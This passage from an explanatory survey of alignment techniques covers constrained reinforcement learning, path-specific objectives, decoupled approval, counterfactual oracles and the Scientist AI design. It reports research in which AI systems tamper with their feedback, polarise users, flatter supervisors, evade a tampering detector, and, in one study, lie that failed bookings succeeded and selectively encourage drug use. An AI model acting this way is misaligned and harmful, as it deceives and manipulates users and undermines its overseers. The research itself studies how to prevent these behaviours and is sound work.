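With a tolerance of 9, the best policy was partly random, as in the market example. When there were few pedestrians on the first road, the car sometimes drove at the speed limit and sometimes above it.

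Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to program the car so that it never sped among many pedestrians and committed at most one lesser violation per trip on average. When the experts wrote these requirements as a constraint, every resulting policy met them and was as fast as the requirements allowed. When they changed the reward instead, most policies either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow, and the work took an average of 45 minutes instead of 24. Seven people is a small sample, but the market example suggests why changing the reward was harder, since a fixed penalty tends to produce either too much harm or too much caution.

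A fixed penalty is enough when the aim is the least possible harm. For the delivery robot, any price above 30 makes route B the only best choice. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. Their agent maximises

own reward + w × ethical reward,

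where the ethical reward punishes breaches of norms and rewards praiseworthy acts. They call a policy ethical if no other policy does better on either count. If such a policy exists, they show, some weight w makes every optimal policy ethical. The proof relies on there being finitely many policies that don't use chance. Each unethical one stops being optimal once w is large enough, so the designer can use the largest weight that any of them requires.

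Their example is a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's way.

| Policy | Own reward | Ethical reward | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside, even at another agent | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Put the rubbish in a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

With w at 0.71, the agent learned to use the bin in fewer than 1,500 rounds, although this gave it only about an eighth of the first policy's own reward. The guarantee holds at the optimum, so, as Dargasz notes, the agent must first learn a policy close enough to the best one. There may also be no ethical policy, as when the bridge robot's duty to rescue people conflicts with its duty not to push anyone in.

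*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to several ranked values. In its example, a self-driving car behaves differently depending on how the designer ranks safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own task). In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object that a fixed ranking gives each value the same relative importance in every situation, although a promise that should yield to an emergency might outweigh someone's welfare in another situation. They also object to treating achievement as a moral value, because a designer who ranks it above comfort trains the car to put its own task before a moral consideration.

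### Side constraints and risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people's rights are *side constraints*, which restrict what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing the total number of rights violations. A constrained MDP instead limits expected harm.

A limit on expected harm still permits harm. A robot limited to 0.05 expected collisions per delivery may knock over about 50 people in 1,000 deliveries, and if causing harm increases reward, the best policy causes as much harm as the limit allows. In the study by Svegliato and colleagues, every policy written as a constraint resulted in exactly the one violation allowed. A careful driver, by contrast, doesn't cause more accidents just because the accident rate is below an acceptable level.

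A constrained MDP can also favour harming one person to protect others. If the cost counts everyone who falls into the river, pushing one person in to stop two others from falling reduces the cost, even though Nozick's constraint forbids it.

The limit also applies to policies rather than individual actions. When the random draw sends the robot through the market, the people there face the full 0.2 risk, even though the robot usually goes around. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, unlike right and wrong, good and bad come in degrees. A cost function measures degrees of badness, and the limit separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't determine whether crossing the market today is wrong.

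Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that the alternative, forbidding any action that might violate someone's rights, would prohibit too much. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting the skier will save them. Suppose morality absolutely forbids killing the innocent but allows killing a deliberate attacker. Nobody can be certain that the skier means to cause the avalanche. If the slightest chance of innocence rules out shooting, it also rules out practically every use of deadly force in defence of others. A similar ban on any risk of killing a bystander would rule out driving.

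An absolutist could allow shooting the skier if the chance that the skier is innocent is below some threshold, such as 5%. Jackson and Smith reply by adding a second skier, who threatens another ten people. If each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent, shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84%, so shooting both is forbidden.

A constrained MDP with a limit of 0.05 allows this result. Shooting the first skier uses 0.04 of the limit, and the remaining 0.01 lets the agent shoot the second with a probability of only one in four. Whether the second group lives therefore depends partly on which skier came first. It also depends on what the designer counts as one run, because two agents with separate limits could each shoot one skier.

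Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend thresholds in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008). They argue that moral constraints protect individuals, so the agent should consider each skier's chance of innocence separately and may shoot both. A designer could follow this view by giving each person a separate cost and limit, which would also stop the robot from concentrating all the permitted risk on one person. But the total harm could then grow with the number of people. With a limit of 0.05 for each of 1,000 pedestrians, the robot could injure 50 of them in a single run.

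Nozick saw that risk was a problem for his view, and asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights could be and still violate them. A designer can avoid part of the problem by treating deliberate acts and accidents differently. The robot could have an absolute ban on pushing people and a limit on the expected number of collisions. The experts' task similarly combined a ban on speeding among many pedestrians with a limit on lesser violations. Someone still has to choose the limit, but people can at least read the number and argue about it.

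### Learning the cost from human judgements

In the market example, the designer can define the cost by counting collisions. A harmful answer from a language model is harder to define, so *Safe RLHF* (2023), which uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has the system learn the cost. People compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements train a cost model. The cost model also learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, as *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains. It is trained to give the more harmful answer in a pair a higher score, and to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. A Lagrangian method then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the expected cost under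 a limit.

*Safe RLHF* starts from the stricter aim that every answer should be safe, but relaxes this to a limit on average cost because nobody can check every possible answer. Safe answers can have negative costs, which offset the positive costs of dangerous ones. If nine safe answers cost −1 each and one dangerous answer costs 9, the average is 0, and the model meets a limit of zero. The average is therefore less protective here than in the market example, where a harmless delivery costs 0 and can dilute the cost of a collision but never cancel it.

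*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even this average limit. It proposes a method that guarantees this with high probability. The guarantee still concerns the cost model's scores, which depend on what that model learned from people's judgements. If the people who compared the answers overlooked some kind of harm, the cost model may score it as safe, and the language model can then do that harm without it counting towards the limit.

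## Removing the incentive to influence people

A recommender that earns reward for clicks can raise its score by learning what its users like, or by changing what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for any other. Based on studies of polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that each article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

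Showing this user only left-wing articles would earn about 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the maximum, those ten would earn about one click and the 20 left-wing articles that followed would earn 15, for a total of about 16. The trained system learned a strategy of this kind. It tested each user's leanings, showed mostly articles from the opposing side, and then returned to articles the user agreed with. It did this to four of the five kinds of user, all but the centrist.

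A designer could try to limit polarisation, as in a constrained MDP. But someone would then have to decide how much a person's politics may change, and which changes are improvements.

### Delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar et al.) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example. People disagree about which are better, and even if they agreed, it might be wrong to build that ranking into a machine.

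A reward can be hard to write for other reasons. The designers may have only a vague idea of what they want. The agent may be able to alter the mechanism that delivers its reward, so a penalty for doing so might never arrive. The law may forbid the goal, as it can forbid deliberately moving a share price. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences.

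Leaving delicate state out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive to influence it. The political recommender was rewarded for clicks, not for polarising people, but polarised users clicked more. Farquhar and colleagues therefore keep the reward and change which effects of an action count towards it.

### Scoring actions as if tastes had not changed

Their method has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a default action, such as showing a random article.
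2. A program predicts how the delicate state would develop after the default action.
3. The program scores each candidate action by the reward it would earn if the delicate state had developed in that way. Everything else responds to the candidate action as usual.
4. The agent trains on this score.

Write a for the candidate action, ā for the default, Z_a and Z_ā for how the delicate state would develop after each, and U for total reward. Ordinary training maximises E[U(a, Z_a)]. The new score is

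E[U(a, Z_ā)].

Farquhar and colleagues call this a *path-specific objective* because it counts an action's effects along some causal paths and ignores effects that run through the delicate state.

Suppose a recommender can show a user either a gardening guide or a scandal today. If the user returns tomorrow, it will show a new scandal. After the default action, a returning user would click on the new scandal half the time.

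| | Gardening guide | Scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click today | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the user returns | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a click tomorrow, with the tastes today's article produces | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a click tomorrow, with default tastes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary score | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.14 |
| Path-specific score | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.90 |

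Ordinary training favours the scandal because showing it gives the user a taste for scandals. Myopic training would also favour the scandal, by 0.6 to 0.5, because it ignores whether the user comes back. The path-specific score favours the guide. It lets the recommender plan ahead to earn the user's loyalty, but gives it no credit for changing the user's tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no control incentive over the delicate state. In the causal influence diagram for the new objective, no path leads from the agent's action to the delicate state, so the action can't affect the reward through that state. An inaccurate prediction in step 2 doesn't bring the incentive back, as long as the prediction doesn't depend, directly or indirectly, on the agent's choice.

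The most principled way to make the prediction is to simulate a trusted default policy. A designer who can't do this can instead apply a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, or assume the state stays at its present value. The redesigned recommender from Everitt and colleagues took the last approach, earning reward for clicks predicted from users' original opinions.

In a small test of freezing, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and freezes it, training scores the short route as if the person were still blocking it, so the agent takes the long route.

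Suppose the agent sometimes acts at random and knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way, because the person is now in the river. Farquhar and colleagues see this as useful flexibility, since the agent adapts to changes it had no reason to cause, but nothing in the objective makes it stop to help.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender earned a reward of 1 for each click, and clicks made users more loyal, so they appeared more often. Population-based training ran for 2,000 steps and copied the best recommenders every ten steps.

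The researchers treated users' interests, but not users' loyalty, as delicate because they thought a recommender may earn loyalty through good service. They used the path-specific score to decide which recommenders to copy.

Across 100 repetitions, all three ways of predicting users' interests slowed the drift in those interests. Simulating a default policy that picked articles at random worked slightly better than the other two. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

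But the simulated users' interests still drifted. Users came to like whatever they saw, so even a recommender that always chose at random changed their interests. Accurate recommenders changed them faster because they kept showing users the same topics.

Krueger and colleagues tried to reduce the drift by swapping recommenders between copies of the simulation. This slowed both learning and drift at first, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift grew. Farquhar and colleagues explain that each recommender returns to the same copy every few steps, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

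### Decoupled approval

A personal assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied might learn to make the user easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a different way to remove this incentive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and it learns only from that rating. As in MONA, the rating covers the action's long-term usefulness, and training is myopic.

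Suppose an assistant can help or flatter. The supervisor's honest rating is 1 for helping and 0 for flattery, but flattery puts the supervisor in a mood that adds 10 to the next rating, whichever action is being rated. If the supervisor rates the action the assistant has just taken, flattery gets a rating of 10 and helping gets 1.

Suppose the assistant uses decoupled approval and flatters half the time. The good mood from flattery adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions, because the assistant chooses the action it carries out independently of the one it asks about. Helping averages 6 and flattery 5, so helping keeps the 1-point lead it has in honest ratings. Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a path-specific objective whose default is a second action sampled from the agent's own policy.

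Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is the same as with honest ratings if tampering adds the same amount to every rating. They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises only its own rating, as when the assistant persuades the supervisor that flattery is helpful. They suggest that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough. For example, if the bonus of 10 went only to ratings of flattery, an assistant that flattered 5% of the time would raise flattery's average rating by just 0.5, and helping would still be rated higher. Flattery would be rated higher if the assistant flattered more than 10% of the time.

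The method was tested in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push or carry. The approval ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from rewards it could not tamper with.

| Training | Runs with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
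| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with a reward the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic approval accounted for most of the improvement. An agent trained this way had no reason to seek out the blocks, but it used them when it came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The tampering detector worked well on an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

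### Recommenders and chatbots that shift preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, keep the reward for influence but add terms to offset it. The objective scores the items users choose by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random recommender, then adds the three scores.

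They tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable as their tastes moved towards certain points. The table compares two recommenders that planned for the long term.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Ordinary objective | Three-part objective |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes under a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |

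The ordinary recommender gave users items they enjoyed but would originally have found worthless. The three-part objective largely prevented this, though engagement, measured by users' tastes at the time, fell by about 30%. Results were similar when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from their past choices, which is all a real company would have.

Chatbots can learn to influence people even in very short conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of the therapy users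 rewarded such advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them that advice, while behaving properly with everyone else.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect. Under both remedies, the assistant could still gain from influencing the user's rating.

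A path-specific objective would be hard to apply here. The developer would have to predict how users would have rated a reply if it hadn't swayed them, and a single reply may both inform and sway a user.

### Harm that remains

In the two-article example, suppose the scandal's chance of a click today were 0.7 instead of 0.6. Its path-specific score would rise to 1.0, above the guide's 0.95. The recommender would show the scandal, and the user would develop a taste for scandals as a side effect.

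The method therefore assumes that influence does little harm when the agent isn't aiming for it. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability* and compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people think critically and hear from many sides. But if the articles that most interest a user also radicalise them, a recommender can do serious harm without any incentive to radicalise. It is hard to prove that a system is stable, though one example can show that it isn't.

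*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which an assistant that judges its actions by a person's default preferences (those he would have had without the assistant) still has reason to influence him. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement, and he would dislike the life if he had it. Judging by his default preferences, the assistant will push him into poetry and keep him there, though he is unhappy.

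Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. By this definition the assistant has an incentive for influence, but it has no control incentive, because it gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences.

A stricter objective would require preferences to develop exactly as they would without the system. In most of the examples studied, doing nothing was the only policy that met this requirement. Another proposed objective would allow influence only when every version of the person, before and after the change, would prefer the result to inaction. But if those versions disagree enough, the system again has to do nothing.

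### Useful influence

An AI with no incentive to influence people also has no incentive to teach them. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a player who may be weak or strong tries to avoid attack by appearing strong. Ordinary training taught the weak player to bluff, but the path-specific objective made it honest.

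In the other game, a player sees a number and sends a signal to a partner, who bets on the number. The player earns reward only through the partner's bet, so cutting that path left the player with nothing to learn. A shield that rejected deceptive policies did better, because the player still had a reason to report the number honestly. But the shield checked every possible situation, which may be infeasible in larger problems.

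A designer could remove fewer of the paths through which an AI system influences its overseer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes a system that earns an overseer's trust from one that captures the overseer. Both affect the overseer's beliefs, so a test for any path through those beliefs can't distinguish them. But a system that earns trust affects those beliefs only through the overseer's accurate observation of its conduct. If the designer can separate that path from the others, a path-specific objective could keep it and remove the rest.

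### Estimating and choosing the default

Experiments usually can't measure the effects that a path-specific score requires. In the recommender example, today's article affects whether the user returns, and a return visit can affect both clicks and tastes. The score includes the visit's effect on clicks but not its effect on tastes. It therefore describes a user who came back after reading today's article but whose tastes developed as they would have under the default action, and no experiment can observe such a user. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can measure effects within a single step, and that a simulator can calculate the others if its causal model is right.

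*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that when experimenters temporarily change a feed on a real platform, the recommender learns from users' responses and may keep showing them a different feed after the experiment ends. Their later clicks may then reflect the changed feed rather than a lasting change in taste.

Someone also has to choose the default. For a news recommender, it could be random articles, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. People might become more polarised under some of these defaults, and that polarisation would then count as natural in the score. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for how far a system may shift preferences away from a baseline, but it acknowledges that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and development.

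### Which parts of manipulation the method removes

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four elements in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A path-specific objective removes the *incentive* to influence whatever the designer has marked as delicate. Carroll and colleagues say such methods hide the incentive, because influence would still bring more clicks in the real world. An outer training loop that counts actual clicks can therefore reward influence again.

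On one definition, a system has *intent* if it acts as though it has planned how its behaviour will serve some objective. Farquhar and colleagues interpret their agent as not intending to use the delicate state. But a language model can also learn manipulative habits by imitating human writing, and later training with a path-specific objective may not remove them.

The method does not address *covertness*, the degree to which people are unaware that a system is influencing them. A recommender trained with a path-specific objective may still change people's tastes without their noticing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Side effects may also still cause *harm*.

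Carroll and colleagues also point out that people can consent to influence. Someone might ask a recommender to get them interested in mathematics. Doing so need not be covert or harmful, but if the designer has marked tastes as delicate, the recommender is not rewarded for creating that interest.

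## Predictors never rewarded for the effects of their answers

A system that only answers questions can still influence people. If a widely trusted AI forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Training that rewards correct forecasts rewards this *self-fulfilling prediction*, even if the bank would have survived without the forecast.

A predictor can make its forecast accurate by steering the world towards it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil.

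A path-specific objective could remove the incentive to steer if the designer listed everything an answer might affect. But a system that answers questions on any subject might affect almost anything, so researchers have looked for ways to train predictors without rewarding any effect of their answers.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed an early remedy. An *oracle* is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

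1. The oracle gives a number o as its forecast of some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close o was.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². On average this rule gives the highest score when o is the expected value of F, so the best answer is

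o = E[F | erasure].

In an erasure, the answer o can't affect F because nobody reads it. When people read it, the reward is 0 whatever they do next. The oracle therefore has no control incentive over its readers. This guarantee holds at the optimum and assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies, whose profits would be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25 if nobody read a forecast. If people did read one, the company's profit became 0.7 times its original value plus 0.6 times the forecast. A small neural network learned to predict what the companies would earn if nobody read its forecasts, and its error on that task fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6, the network forecast 6 and the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

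An oracle scored on its published forecasts would score best by forecasting 10.5 for the same company, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast is exactly right, but only because people read it.

The counterfactual oracle's error is useful when people want warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes people will prove the answer false by acting on it. A counterfactual oracle describes the accident that would happen if nobody received the warning.

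The method restricts which questions people can ask. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment even when an erasure hides the answer, because otherwise there is no outcome to score the forecast against. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, since the first oracle's forecast would then have to account for people reading the second one's answer. And because the oracle learns only from erasures, users go without an answer each time it learns. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this problem with a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning.

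### Separating what people say from what is true

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more ambitious design called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement, with any relevant context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero, the non-profit Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, gives the example statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the answer 0.05.

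In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio traced the unwanted goals of current language models to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate human writing and can pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for results. Scientist AI changes the data to address the first problem and the training objective to address the second.

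Before training, a program labels every record as either a *factual observation* or a *communication act*. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. "The Earth is flat" enters the data only as "the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true.

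The predictor then has to explain why people said what they said. For every claim in the data, a second component, the *Explainer*, must propose the truth of the claim as one possible explanation, and the predictor must give that explanation a probability. Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. Before the announcement, the chance that the drug works is 30%. The company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the drug worked and 0.6 if it didn't. The probability that the drug works is now

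0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39.

The announcement is weak evidence because the company would probably have made it even if its claim were false. A thousand copies of it on the internet would add almost no evidence, but they would make a model that imitates text more likely to repeat the claim.

This calculation is a small case of Bayesian updating. The *prior*, P₀, assigns a probability to every possible causal model of the world, with simpler models getting higher probabilities. The *posterior*, Pₙ, is the prior updated on the n records in the dataset. Training penalises the predictor for differing from the posterior, and the penalty is zero only when all its answers match. The dataset is fixed before training starts, so no answer can change the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if it reports this posterior. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the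 data are poor.

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a problem this large, so a real predictor will only approximate it. The factual form also may not keep its meaning across subjects. Most factual observations will come from mathematics, computing and the sciences, while many of the questions people care about concern psychology or politics, where nearly all the data are communication acts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if the method failed there, the predictor would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. It seems possible that the network would instead learn that "X is true" means "educated people would say X" and answer confidently, which would be worse.

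Bengio and colleagues argue that such a misreading would explain the data less well than the intended meaning does. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay consistent across translations and whether the predictor distinguishes "X" from "someone said X".

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the Scientist AI predictor can account for people reading its answers. It learns to answer questions of the form "if the system published the answer q, how likely would y be?" Each question has one correct answer because it specifies q.

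Ordinary code around the predictor, called the *scaffold*, then looks for an answer that would remain correct after publication. In the company example, the only such forecast is 10.5. Other cases may have several. If voters tend to back whichever candidate the system expects to win, forecasting a win for either one could prove correct. The scaffold must choose between such answers by a written rule that people can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. The system still influences the election under such a rule.

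Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview for general readers, that getting accurate answers to these what-if questions is still an open problem.

### Consequence invariance

The training must also satisfy Bengio and colleagues' condition of *consequence invariance*. Informally, no part of training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers. This applies to outer training loops too, so developers may not choose between saved versions of the network by how well their published forecasts turned out. Later outcomes may enter the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

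The formal version is a symmetry, like the equivariance of a hiring model that ignores the order of applicants, except that it swaps possible futures instead of people. Let σ be a rearrangement of all possible worlds that leaves the past alone and maps every set of worlds to one with the same prior probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every query it can receive in both forms,

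Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

The exact posterior has this property because it depends only on the prior, which σ preserves, and on past data. A partly trained network will almost certainly lack it, because it starts from random weights and makes asymmetric errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the symmetry only of the training process, which must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike.

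They illustrate the symmetry with a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. The predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and that becomes the true probability as long as it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so requiring accuracy alone still lets the predictor influence which way the marker tends to move.

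The table gives the forecasts of three predictors at five positions of the marker.

| Where the predictor steers | −15 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| To 10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| To 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

The relevant σ swaps left and right. It preserves the prior as long as the prior treats mirror-image forecasts as equally likely. Invariance then requires the forecast at any position z to satisfy

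Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

A predictor that pushes the marker to the right when the marker is at 5 must push it equally hard to the left when it is at −5, so the predictor can't drive the marker to 10 from both sides.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits. First, the symmetry doesn't protect against steering toward a target that the swap leaves in place. The swap leaves 0 in place, so if 0 were the harmful outcome, the requirement would allow a predictor to bring it about. The second row of the table has a related weakness. Its predictor can't favour 10 over −10 but can still drive the marker away from the middle.

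Second, the protection depends on how many symmetries map the harmful event to a different event that a query can describe. They give a better case, in which the marker moves round a ring and a random shift after deployment makes every position equally likely. An invariant predictor can't steer towards any position, because for any two positions some symmetry maps one to the other. They don't analyse how many useful symmetries the real world has. A pandemic, for instance, has no obvious mirror image. Reshuffling chance events would map it to some equally likely set of futures, but that set might have no description short enough for a query, and the requirement covers only queries.

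They also leave open how the two versions of consequence invariance relate. They argue that an objective that rewards preferred outcomes breaks the symmetry, but have not yet worked out whether omitting such rewards is enough to satisfy it.

### Comparing an answer with silence

An accurate answer can be dangerous. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing this figure, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of harm if the system gives the answer and the probability of harm if it gives none.

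This check, the *guardrail*, compares the two risks in log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. LawZero supposes a 30% risk of harm if the system answers. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the log-odds would rise by −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, and the guardrail would block the answer under any sensible threshold.

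Log-odds measure relative change, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%. The comparison also treats silence as the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is risky need separate analysis. The therapy assistant's situation would be one of these.

The guardrail resembles a shield, but its model of the world is learned and its rule can be written in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designers and call it a very difficult normative question. They argue that the definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and training never optimises against it. If the wording is ambiguous, the predictor should spread its probability over the possible meanings, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

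The predictor has no moral standard of its own. LawZero says that the predictor can predict whether an action would violate a moral principle but "does not itself care" about such principles. The data presents the statement "torture is wrong" as something a person said. Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the predictor will converge on moral truth.

An honest answer can also favour one side in a conflict. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI whose advice to a defender contains enough information to sabotage the attacker. The advice reverses their roles, so it becomes unclear which of them the AI should help. The designers would have to settle this in their definition of harm, because requiring accurate answers doesn't settle it.

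### What the safety bound says

In practice, training doesn't reach the optimum, so Bengio and colleagues also try to put an upper bound on the chance that it produces a dangerous predictor at any stage.

They call a predictor *dangerous* if using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit the designers set. The comparison is again with a system that never answers. Their theorem is

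chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The networks that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

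The proof just averages over the bands. What matters is whether C × R is small, and the wider argument needs several assumptions.

| Assumption | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Dangerous networks are rare in every band (R is small) | An argument from geometry |
| Training doesn't favour them much (C is small) | An argument that nothing in training rewards harmful effects |
| Training is consequence-invariant | A requirement for future designs |
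| Nobody chose the prior or the data to steer the predictor | Assumed |
| With the exact posterior, the guardrail would keep total risk within the limit | Assumed, or checked for each use |

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and therefore no tests of these assumptions. They need the last assumption because the risks from many answers can add up to an unacceptable total even when each is acceptable alone, as with the shielded robot's repeated trips onto the ramp.

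The bound also measures danger by the posterior rather than the facts, so it leaves out any hazard that the data show no sign of. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or interactions between several predictors.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a mental-health chatbot causes such harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one network in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

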